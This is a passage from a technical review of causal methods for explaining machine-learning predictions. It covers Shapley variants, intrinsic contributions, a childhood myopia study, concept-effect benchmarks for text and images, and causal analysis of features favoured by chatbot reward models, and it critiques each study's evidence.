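The noise has a standard deviation of 10. At a glucose reading of 130, the chance of diabetes is about 87% for a patient who ate 40 units of carbohydrate and 1% for one who ate 80, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. With ordinary Shapley values, a big breakfast therefore appears to protect against diabetes. This is collider bias, in which two independent causes become associated among cases with the same value of their common effect.

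Martin and Haufe consider the negative score spurious. It is spurious as a statement about diabetes, but it correctly describes a model trained on these data, which returns a lower risk when someone enters a larger breakfast and the same glucose reading. The total effect of breakfast on an ideal model's prediction is zero, because eating more raises the glucose reading by exactly the amount the model subtracts for the larger breakfast.

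Their remedy, the cc-Shapley value ("cc" stands for causal context), replaces each step of the Shapley calculation with

E[Y | x, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where Y is the outcome. One observes x but sets the other inputs in S. Setting glucose breaks its link with breakfast, so breakfast carries no information about diabetes and scores zero. Glucose keeps its positive score, since a high reading is still a sign of diabetes.

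Neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes, so do-Shapley values for the outcome would be zero for both. The positive cc-Shapley value for glucose shows that cc-Shapley values measure how informative an input is about an outcome. They are useful for finding informative variables, but they don't measure the effect of changing an input, which is what the ACE measures.

### Intrinsic causal contributions

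Another way to divide credit is by where the variation in the output originates. Saha and colleagues explain this with a relay race. If the first runner hands over the baton late and the second hands it over later still, the second runner's intrinsic contribution is only the extra delay.

The calculation replaces each input with the noise that produced it. When c causes a, write e for the noise in a. The output is then

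y = 2(0.9c + e) + b² = 1.8c + 2e + b²

The three terms have variances of 3.24, 0.76 and 2, which add up to the output's variance of 6. The intrinsic contributions are therefore 54% for c, 13% for a and 33% for b. Although the model uses a but not c, c gets about four times as much credit as a because most of the variation in a comes from c.

If the noise terms interact, a term's share depends on which others have already been counted. Saha and colleagues average this share either over all orders, as Shapley values do, or only over orders in which causes come before their effects. To average over all orders, they train an invertible network that turns noise into inputs according to the graph. Averaging over only the causal orders requires just conditional expectations from the records, provided that the graph is right and there are no hidden common causes.

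They sometimes seem to confuse intrinsic contributions with direct effects when interpreting the scores. In their simulated data, a variable W affects the outcome only through two other variables, and they regard its near-zero score as expected for that reason. That reasoning would fit a measure of direct effects, but this measure is supposed to include contributions made through other variables. The score may still be correct if W contributes little variation.

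On the COMPAS data, the version that respects causal order ranked recidivism first, while most other methods put the number of prior offences first. To investigate, Saha and colleagues trained a classifier on each feature alone. The F₁ scores, a measure of accuracy, were 0.896 for recidivism and 0.891 for prior offences, a difference too small to show which feature matters more.

The next table shows how much the credit given to c depends on the direction of one arrow. Both columns use the same data and model.

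| Measure for c | If c causes a | If a causes c |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of c = 1, relative to the average | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect of c = 1, relative to the average | 1.8 | 0 |
| do-Shapley value when a = 1 and c = 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Intrinsic contribution | 54% | 0% |

### The myopia study

The study of childhood myopia by Jin and colleagues is a rare attempt to apply ACEs to a real dataset whose inputs cause one another. It followed 3,112 schoolchildren in Anyang, China, from about age seven, with yearly examinations between 2011 and 2017. The analysis used the 2,748 with complete records.

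A small network classified each child as myopic or not from 16 inputs, which covered behaviour, diet, physiology, the shape of the eye and whether the parents wore glasses. It was right about 93.5% of the time, the same as logistic regression.

Jin and colleagues used the PC algorithm to find out which inputs cause which. It starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes the connection between any two that are independent once certain others are known. It uses patterns in the remaining connections to turn some of them into arrows from cause to effect. The resulting graph had 15 arrows among 10 of the inputs. Most pointed to eyeball length and refraction, which measures how far the eye's focus is off.

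They then sorted the inputs into three kinds and treated each differently:

- Isolated units have no causal links to other inputs. For these, they used the Taylor shortcut of the 2019 paper.
- Pure units cause other inputs but share no common cause with the output. Jin and colleagues estimated each path's effect by multiplying regression coefficients along it, added up the paths, and put the adjusted means and covariances into the Taylor formula.
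- Confounded units are eye length and refraction, which have causes that also affect the output. Here they added up the effects between neighbouring groups of values, as described earlier, after weighting the records to balance the common causes.

They compared the direction of each effect with clinical research:

| Kind | Agreed with clinical findings | Contradicted them | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
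| Isolated | pulse rate, time outdoors | near work, carbonated drinks, eggs | white meat |
| Pure | height, gender, parents' glasses, near and distance focusing, two measures of corneal curvature | none | red meat |
| Confounded | eye length, refraction | none | none |

Eleven of the 16 trends agreed with earlier studies. For example, a higher pulse rate lowered the predicted chance of myopia, and greater height raised it. In the graph, height acted through a longer eyeball, which changed the refraction. Carbonated drinks lowered the predicted chance, although earlier studies link them to more myopia. Jin and colleagues suggest that this is because consumption was unevenly distributed across groups of children. The result for eggs is unclear, because their description of the curve agrees with earlier studies but they count it as a contradiction.

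The agreement is less impressive than it looks because lower refraction was very likely to raise the predicted chance of myopia. Jin and colleagues defined a child as myopic if refraction fell to −0.5 dioptres or below during the study, and the network received a measure of refraction from the same years. The inputs also included six-year averages and totals, so the network was partly detecting myopia that had already developed.

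The method's Taylor shortcut is also unreliable for this network because it uses ReLU units. Weighting the records is unnecessary for estimating a direct effect on the network's output, because one can set the input and run the network. Weighting could help estimate how refraction responds to eye length, but after that, running the network would be enough.

Jin and colleagues tested their estimates by resampling the data, adding random common causes, and substituting meaningless inputs or outcomes. For the pure units, all errors were below 10%. These tests show that the estimates are stable, but an estimate can be just as stable even if it is based on a wrong arrow. The three contradictions may be the most useful result, since they show for which inputs the network or the data should be examined before a clinic relies on either.

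### From the prediction to the real outcome

Jin and colleagues, like many readers of effect curves, hope to learn about the outcome as well as the model. Zhao and Hastie say learning about the outcome requires a model that predicts well, a causal diagram based on knowledge of the subject, and a suitable plot. The diagram has to satisfy the back-door conditions described in the previous section.

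A model can predict a cause from its effect, so good predictions don't show that changing an input would change the outcome. In Zhao and Hastie's example, hours of study determine a student's grade. A teacher can use a model to estimate how long students studied from their grades. Raising a student's grade in the model raises the estimate, but giving the student extra points doesn't change how long they studied.

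A good model can also miss a real effect. Suppose the outcome is 2a + b² plus noise, and c causes a. A model that has learned this formula has a flat partial dependence curve for c, although changing c by one unit in the world changes the outcome by 1.8. The back-door conditions fail because the curve averages over a, which is an effect of c. A model trained without a would learn 1.8c + b², and its curve for c would have the right slope. So including every available input can be a mistake when estimating a total effect.

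#### Recognising direct causes

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, try to do without a full graph. For each yes-or-no input, they calculate the average direct effect on the model's output of changing it from 0 to 1. They state that this average is nonzero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

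- the model reproduces the outcome's probabilities exactly
- there are no unobserved variables
- no input is an effect of the outcome
- the data contain no independences except those that the causal graph implies

The third condition is much easier to check than a full graph. Biologists, for example, may know that genes affect a protein without knowing how the genes affect one another. The breakfast example violates this condition because diabetes raises glucose. As a result, breakfast has a nonzero effect on the prediction even though it doesn't cause diabetes.

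But a direct cause can have an average effect of zero, which the theorem doesn't seem to account for. Take the earlier logic gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose both inputs are 1 in 27% of records, both are 0 in 47%, only the first is 1 in 3%, and only the second is 1 in 23%. Setting the first input to 1 instead of 0 lowers the output in the half of the records where the second input is 1 and raises it in the other half. The average effect is zero, although the first input is a direct cause and is correlated with the output, so the fourth condition doesn't rule this case out. A nonzero average is therefore stronger evidence that an input is a direct cause than a zero average is that it isn't.

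Unobserved variables weaken the result further. If a direct cause is missing from the data, its observed causes and effects can have nonzero averages in its place, as can some inputs that are merely associated with those causes and effects. Cheng and colleagues show that testing for independence from the outcome removes some of these false positives. They consider a causal interpretation impossible if a missing cause has no observed cause or effect.

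#### FADO

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, skip the predictive model and estimate effects on the outcome directly from a table of data. They rescale each input to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and define its effect as

(E[Y | do(x = 1)] − E[Y | do(x = −1)]) / standard deviation of Y

A network was trained to predict the inputs' causal effects from data alone, using many datasets simulated from random causal models for which those effects could be calculated. Given a new table, the trained network estimates the effect of every input at once, without a causal graph.

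The simulations still contain the causal assumptions. If the outcome is the running example's output, the effect of c is about 1.47 if c causes a, and 0 if it doesn't. Because the inputs are normally distributed, the data can't distinguish these cases. The best possible estimate is an average of the two effects, weighted by how common each case was in the simulations. The definition also gives b an effect of zero, since b² is the same at 1 and −1.

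In simulated tests, the correlation between FADO's estimates and the true effects was 0.98 for linear models with non-normal noise, 0.83 with hidden common causes and 0.79 with normal noise. SHAP's correlations were between 0.34 and 0.64, which is unsurprising because it explains predictions rather than estimating causal effects. do-Shapley values computed from the true causal model did better than FADO when there were hidden common causes and worse in the other three settings.

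The evidence from real data is mixed. Across 124 randomised trials, FADO's estimates for the treatment had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' results. FADO's input didn't identify the treatment column, but anyone who knew which column it was could obtain the trials' results by subtracting one average from another.

Another test used a marketing experiment that randomly assigned customers to receive an e-mail and recorded whether they visited a website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that was a noisy copy of the outcome and therefore had no effect on it. FADO estimated an effect of 1.03 for this column and −0.01 for the e-mail. Flaxman and colleagues conclude that FADO ranks inputs reliably but doesn't estimate the size of effects accurately. On these data, however, it also got the ranking wrong, because it placed the added column above the e-mail.

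### The cost of a causal graph

Calculating an input's direct effect on a model's output doesn't require a causal graph, but calculating total effects, do-Shapley values, cc-Shapley values or intrinsic contributions does. Just ten variables allow about 4 × 10^18 possible graphs. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are sensitive to errors in the graph and that their approach has no built-in protection against such errors.

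Algorithms such as PC narrow the choice of graph but often leave more than one. When Loftus and colleagues applied PC to data on breast tumours, it linked cell size and cell shape but didn't determine which affects the other. They recommend drawing the curves for every plausible graph and showing the range. In the running example, the total effect of c would range from 0 to 1.8 per unit. Reporting this wide range is more honest than giving a single number based on an arrow that can't be justified.

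It therefore makes sense to calculate the direct effect first and add a total effect only if the question is about changing something in the world. Even then, an experiment may make the graph unnecessary. If someone can assign c at random in a few hundred real cases, wait for the other inputs to respond and run the model on the new records, the mean outputs at each value of c give the total effect on the prediction. Recording the outcomes in the same cases would also give the total effect on the outcome.

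## Concepts in text and images as the variables

In every example so far, the variable was an input to the model, so the analyst could set it directly. A language model's inputs are words or parts of words, and an image classifier's are pixels, but people usually want to know the effect of a concept rather than of a single word or pixel. For example, they ask whether gender affects a hiring model's output, or whether the background of a photograph affects its label. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, point out that changing one background pixel makes no difference to a classifier's output, but moving the subject to a different background may change it dramatically.

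Concepts such as gender and background have no input of their own, so an analyst can't overwrite them in every row. The analyst has to make a new text or image in which the concept has a different value, and the new version may differ in other ways too. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to an email's score for each word, regardless of politeness. If making the emails more polite adds 15 words on average, the mean score rises by 0.15. That increase is an effect of politeness only if the extra words are part of being polite, which can't be determined from the model.

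### The causal concept effect

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the causal concept effect of a yes-or-no concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

Each mean is taken over images from a specified generating process, with the concept switched on for one mean and off for the other. According to the paper, the difference between them is the classical average causal effect under another name. It compares two values of the concept directly, so it doesn't need the AIE as a baseline.

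When a concept has more than two values, the paper chooses a base value b, adds up the differences between the mean output at each other value and the mean output at b, and divides by the number of values, N. There are only N − 1 differences, but including b would add zero to the sum, so the result is the average of the mean outputs over all N values minus the mean output at b. If the AIE gives every value equal weight, that average is the AIE, and the result is the ACE of b with its sign reversed. For example, if the mean outputs for three values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the first value is the base, the result is (0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3. The AIE is 0.5, so the ACE of the first value is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

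(The printed formula has no brackets around the difference. Read literally, it subtracts the base once, after the averaging, and gives a nonzero effect to a concept that the classifier ignores. The brackets are presumably just missing.)

None of this says how to produce images with the concept on or off, and most of the difficulty lies there.

### Drawing images from chosen concepts

One option is a model that draws images from a list of settings. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST digits. This kind of network learns to compress images into a few numbers and redraw them from those numbers. They kept the half that draws, whose inputs are the ten on-off switches described earlier for the digit and ten continuous inputs that can capture any other variation. A penalty during training encourages each continuous input to capture a separate aspect of the image.

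They calculated the ACE of each input on the brightness of every pixel. Turning on a digit's switch had a positive effect on the pixels where that digit's strokes go. For the continuous inputs, they turned on the switch for 8 and moved one input from −3 to 3 while drawing the other nine at random. One input seemed to rotate the 8, another seemed to change its size, and the others had no discernible effect.

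Even here, the variables constrain one another. Exactly one digit switch can be on, so turning on the 8 means turning off the other nine.

The result for the digits was almost guaranteed because the network received the digit labels during training. The results for rotation and size are more interesting because the network had no labels for them. But the names "rotation" and "size" come from looking at the pictures, and an input that mainly rotates a digit might also thicken its strokes.

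The output in this experiment is a drawing, not a prediction, so to find out how rotation affects a digit classifier, one would pass the drawings to the classifier and average its outputs. The answer would apply to drawn digits, which may lack details that the classifier uses in real ones.

### Features inside a network

An image classifier also computes its own features, which are easy to set but have no human names. Wang and colleagues use the ACEs of these features to train a classifier rather than explain one. They want the classifier to work on kinds of image missing from its training data, such as sketches when it was trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons.

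They divide the network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a final part that turns the features into a label. For each image, they find the ACE of setting each feature to the value it has in that image. The list of these ACEs is the image's ACE vector. Training then minimises the usual error plus a penalty:

max(distance to same class − distance to different class + 0.05, 0)

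The first distance is between the ACE vectors of the image and a random image of the same class, and the second is between those of the image and a random image of another class. Each distance is a sum of absolute differences. The penalty therefore favors similar ACE vectors for images of dogs, whether they are photographs or cartoons.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one kind of image at a time. The table shows average accuracy on the kind left out.

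| Dataset | Ordinary training | With ACE penalty | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits at six rotations | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Photographs from four collections (VLCS) | 77.8% | 78.1% | 80.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches (PACS) | 87.2% | 87.3% | 87.2% |

Unlike the methods in the last column, the ACE penalty doesn't require labels saying which kind each training image is. Still, the gains over ordinary training are 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, from two runs per dataset, and on the real-world images they are too small to mean much.

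It is also unclear how much causality contributes. Two images of the same class have the same AIE for each feature, so the baseline cancels in the distance between their ACE vectors. The final part of the network is linear, so with its raw scores, only the difference between the two images' features, multiplied by fixed weights, remains. Training a network to make the features of same-class images more similar is a familiar technique that requires no causal argument. A comparison with that technique would have been more informative than most of those in the table.

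### Rewriting text

The obvious way to change a concept in a text is to ask someone to rewrite it. CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham and colleagues released in 2022, contains restaurant reviews that people edited to change one concept, such as the ambiance. The individual causal concept effect is the model's prediction for the edited review minus its prediction for the original, and the average of these differences estimates the CaCE.

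In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues prompt a language model to edit the text because human edits are expensive. The prompt has to specify what stays the same, which depends on a causal graph of the concepts. The language model should hold fixed any concept that influences both the target concept and the prediction. It should allow changes in concepts that the target influences, unless the analyst wants only the direct effect.

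Matching, which can be 1,000 times faster than rewriting texts, searches existing texts for one that has the new value of the concept and is otherwise similar. In tests on CEBaB with 24 concept changes and five models, the rewritten texts gave strong explanations, and using several matches or rewrites instead of one improved every method.

Gat and colleagues propose order-faithfulness as a minimum standard for explanations. A method meets it if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true CaCE. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard, while for methods that use only observed data, one can construct cases where the ranking is wrong. The proof of the first result shows that the expected prediction for an approximate counterfactual equals the interventional one, so the result covers rewrites that are right on average.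 It doesn't establish whether a particular language model's rewrites meet that condition.

One safeguard is to check each rewrite. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, keep a rewrite only if the target concept changed as intended and at most one or two other concepts changed with it. Otherwise they tell the language model what went wrong and let it try again, up to five times. In their example, a patient's strong headache gets worse in the light, and the rewrite removes the sensitivity to light by saying that the headache began this morning. This also adds a time of onset, which a check against a fixed list of concepts would miss unless onset was on the list. The same model also writes the texts, checks them and makes the predictions, so it may miss its own mistakes.

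### Editing images by degrees

Many programs that edit photographs from written instructions have a setting for how strongly to follow the instruction. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, raise this setting in steps, so that a dog's fur, for instance, gets gradually darker. They run the classifier on every version, estimate how fast its output changes at each step, and average the absolute values of these rates. To see whether the result could be noise, they compare it with the results from 10,000 random shuffles of the versions' order.

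Their score extends the causal concept effect to gradual changes, and they use hair colour to show why the steps matter. As brown hair turns grey, a classifier may predict that a young person is older. When the hair is completely white, it may predict "young" again, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white would show no effect. The term b² in the running example behaves the same way. Going from b = −1 to b = 1 doesn't change its value overall, but the absolute slope along the way averages 1. The drawback is that the score doesn't show the direction of the effect.

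A test of the method compared three classifiers trained to distinguish cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary data, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of a light dog changed the predictions of both biased classifiers, while the unbiased one still predicted "dog". Yet the scores for fur colour were similar, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. A high score for one image therefore doesn't mean that the property determines the label. Averaging the scores over all the dark cats separated the classifiers better, giving 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones and 0.0015 for the unbiased one.

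Penzel and Denzler also compared their score with methods that highlight important regions, including LIME and integrated gradients. The task was to predict whether an edit would change the classifier's answer. For the two biased classifiers, their score was right 84% and 82% of the time, and the best competing method about 68% and 67%. But this is weak evidence about which method explains better, because their score is computed from the classifier's outputs on the edited images, and anyone who has those outputs can already see whether the answer changed.

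The most convincing result comes from a simpler edit. In a collection of skin photographs, coloured patches appear beside harmless moles, and a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a mole is harmless. Penzel and Denzler blended patches into pictures of melanomas with gradually increasing opacity. The score was 0.0053 for a network trained on the biased pictures and 0.0006 for the same kind of network trained without patches, and the biased network came to classify the melanomas as harmless. There is little doubt about what this intervention changed, whereas someone has to inspect the results of an image editor, and Penzel and Denzler report some failed edits.

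### Scoring explanations against known effects

Nobody knows the true effect of a concept on a model's prediction in real text, so it is hard to tell which method estimates it best. CEBaB uses human edits as the reference, but a person asked to change one concept may also change others or overlook consequences of the change. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead generate the texts in *LIBERTy* from a structural causal model they wrote.

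Each of their three datasets has at least eight concepts. In the first, a model reads an interview with a nurse and predicts the risk of workplace violence. In the second, it reads a forum post about symptoms and predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza. In the third, it reads a job applicant's personal statement and predicts how well qualified the applicant is. To produce a text and its counterfactual, Toker and colleagues:

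1. Draw values for the concepts from the structural equations.
2. Choose a persona, with details such as hobbies, and a template based on a realistic text.
3. Have the language model GPT-4o write the text from these, with its randomness turned off.
4. Change one concept, recompute the concepts downstream of it with the same noise, and have GPT-4o write again from the same persona and template.

The two texts then differ only because of the intervention. The reference effect is the model's prediction for the second text minus its prediction for the first. The test sets contain 3,247 such pairs, with texts averaging a little over 300 words.

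They compared eight explanation methods on five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 for the tasks, and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The first two columns of numbers are for effects on single texts. Error is the distance from the reference effects, and order is the share of pairs of effects that the method put in the right order. The last column applies the same idea to the overall ranking of concepts.

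| Method | Error | Order | Order, overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Exact matching on predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Matching with an untuned encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
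| Erasing the concept from the model's internal features | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptShap, a version of Shapley values for concepts | – | – | 0.41 |

The erasure method was tested only on the disease data, and neither it nor ConceptShap can be used on GPT-4o, whose internals are closed.

Guessing the direction at random would give an order score of about 0.5, so the language model's rewrites did no better than chance on single texts. This falls far short of the theorem's guarantee and reverses the result on CEBaB, where rewriting beat matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that a language model imitates human editing well, which helps when human edits are the reference, while matching retrieves texts produced by the same process as the LIBERTy references. If so, each benchmark favours the method whose texts resemble its reference texts, and we can't tell from either result which method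 to use on ordinary documents.

The best method's lead also depends on the model. Its error is 0.16 for DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where the next best method has 0.52. This is probably because the matching encoder and the DeBERTa classifier are similar networks trained to predict the same labels, so both give similar representations to the same pairs of texts.

#### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

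The same pairs show how strongly each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities and compare the total with the effect on the true label in their causal model. These are the figures for the workplace violence data:

| | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect on the label | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| Qwen-2.5, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 |
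| Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

The paper concludes that some language models respond little to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them not to. The figures for gender and age fit this, but GPT-4o's response to race is the largest of the five models' and exceeds the true effect. Another possible explanation for the low numbers is that Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o were never trained on this invented data, so they would not have learned to reproduce its effects.

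A nonzero effect is equally hard to interpret as bias, because it is a total effect. In the job applications, changing the gender also changes the education and work experience in the text, so the output could change even if the model doesn't use gender. An auditor looking for discrimination would want a second set of texts in which gender changes but education and work experience stay fixed.

### Concepts that nobody sets

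If experts have labelled the concepts in a set of photographs but the analyst has no reliable way to edit the photographs, the analyst can only study how the labels and the model's predictions vary together. This brings back the problem of hidden common causes, because a list of concepts, unlike a complete list of the model's inputs, can always omit something that is visible in the pixels and affects the output.

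Sani and colleagues point out that a concept can correlate with a classifier's prediction without affecting it. A classifier may respond to only one of the several findings that a disease produces on an X-ray, but the others will also correlate with its prediction. Adjusting for the listed findings may not help if the list omits the one the classifier uses. Sani and colleagues show that even causal Shapley values can then be zero for a concept that does affect the prediction.

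Their solution is the FCI algorithm, a relative of the PC algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. In its graphs, one kind of arrow means that the concept causes the prediction, another that the two share a hidden cause, and a third that the concept may cause the prediction but the data can't rule out a hidden common cause. The only causal knowledge the algorithm needs in advance is that a prediction doesn't change what is in the picture.

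Sani and colleagues first tried it on simulated pictures of bars, circles and triangles, with a classifier that used only the vertical and horizontal bars. A triangle appeared in about 62% of pictures with a horizontal bar and 17% of those without one, so triangles correlated with the predictions. They then removed the horizontal bar from the list of concepts. FCI correctly marked the vertical bar as a possible cause and the triangle as sharing a hidden cause with the prediction. The triangle result is useful because it is a sign that something important is missing from the list.

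Among the possible causes of a network's predictions on photographs of birds in nine groups, wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were the most stable. LIME and SHAP highlighted the bird's body, but this highlighting doesn't distinguish a wing's shape from its pattern. On chest X-rays, FCI picked out three findings that doctors associate with pneumonia.

The X-ray result is weaker evidence than it appears. The data consisted of 120 images with pneumonia and 120 whose reports listed no findings, so the way the researchers chose the images made any finding a sign of pneumonia. FCI can represent this kind of selection, but the researchers left the selection out of their analysis. The method also identifies which concepts are causes without estimating the size of their effects, so it can narrow down a list of concepts but can't replace an ACE.

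### Features of answers that people prefer

Developers train chatbots partly with reward models, which learn from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. In a well-known failure, the reward model learns to favour long answers or certain formatting instead of what people value. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a causal problem. The features of an answer, such as its length or truthfulness, are like treatments in a drug trial, and the person's choice is the outcome.

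The standard model gives each answer a reward r and sets

probability of choosing the first answer = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the rewards are equal. The average effect of length is then the mean change in this probability when someone lengthens the first answer and leaves its other features alone. Suppose the extra length adds 0.5 to the reward. Against an equally good answer, the probability rises from 50% to 62%, but if the first answer was already 3 points ahead, it rises only from 95% to 97%. The average effect on choices therefore depends on which answers people compare, even if the effect on the reward is always the same.

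The effect on the reward can also vary by task. In one of their examples, the ideal answer is more concise for a summary than for a piece of creative writing. Shortening answers could raise the reward for summaries and lower it for creative writing, so the average effect over both might be near zero.

Separating the features is harder because they tend to occur together. Complete answers are rarely short, for instance, so records of past choices contain little evidence about answers that are both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the consequences using answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They simulated choices in which following instructions counted three times as much as truthfulness, and trained reward models on data with different correlations between the two scores. They then tested each model on new answers with the same correlation and on answers with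 a negative one.

| Correlation in training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test, whose accuracies are in the first column, would hardly reveal the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the situation for real reward models is probably similar to the third row.

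The people who choose between answers can also be a hidden common cause. Medical experts, for example, ask more technical questions, which lead to answers full of jargon, and they are also more likely to prefer such answers. Data from their conversations would therefore overstate how much other people like jargon. In a second experiment, the people judging helpfulness and those judging harmlessness saw entirely different kinds of prompts. Reward models trained on their choices were right less than 55% of the time on swapped prompts.

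Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that researchers collect data by deliberately controlling the features of the answers, instead of relying on users' ordinary conversations. This is necessary for learning what people want. Testing whether an existing reward model favours length is easier, because researchers can lengthen a few hundred answers without adding content and score them again, though they must still check that the longer versions say the same thing.
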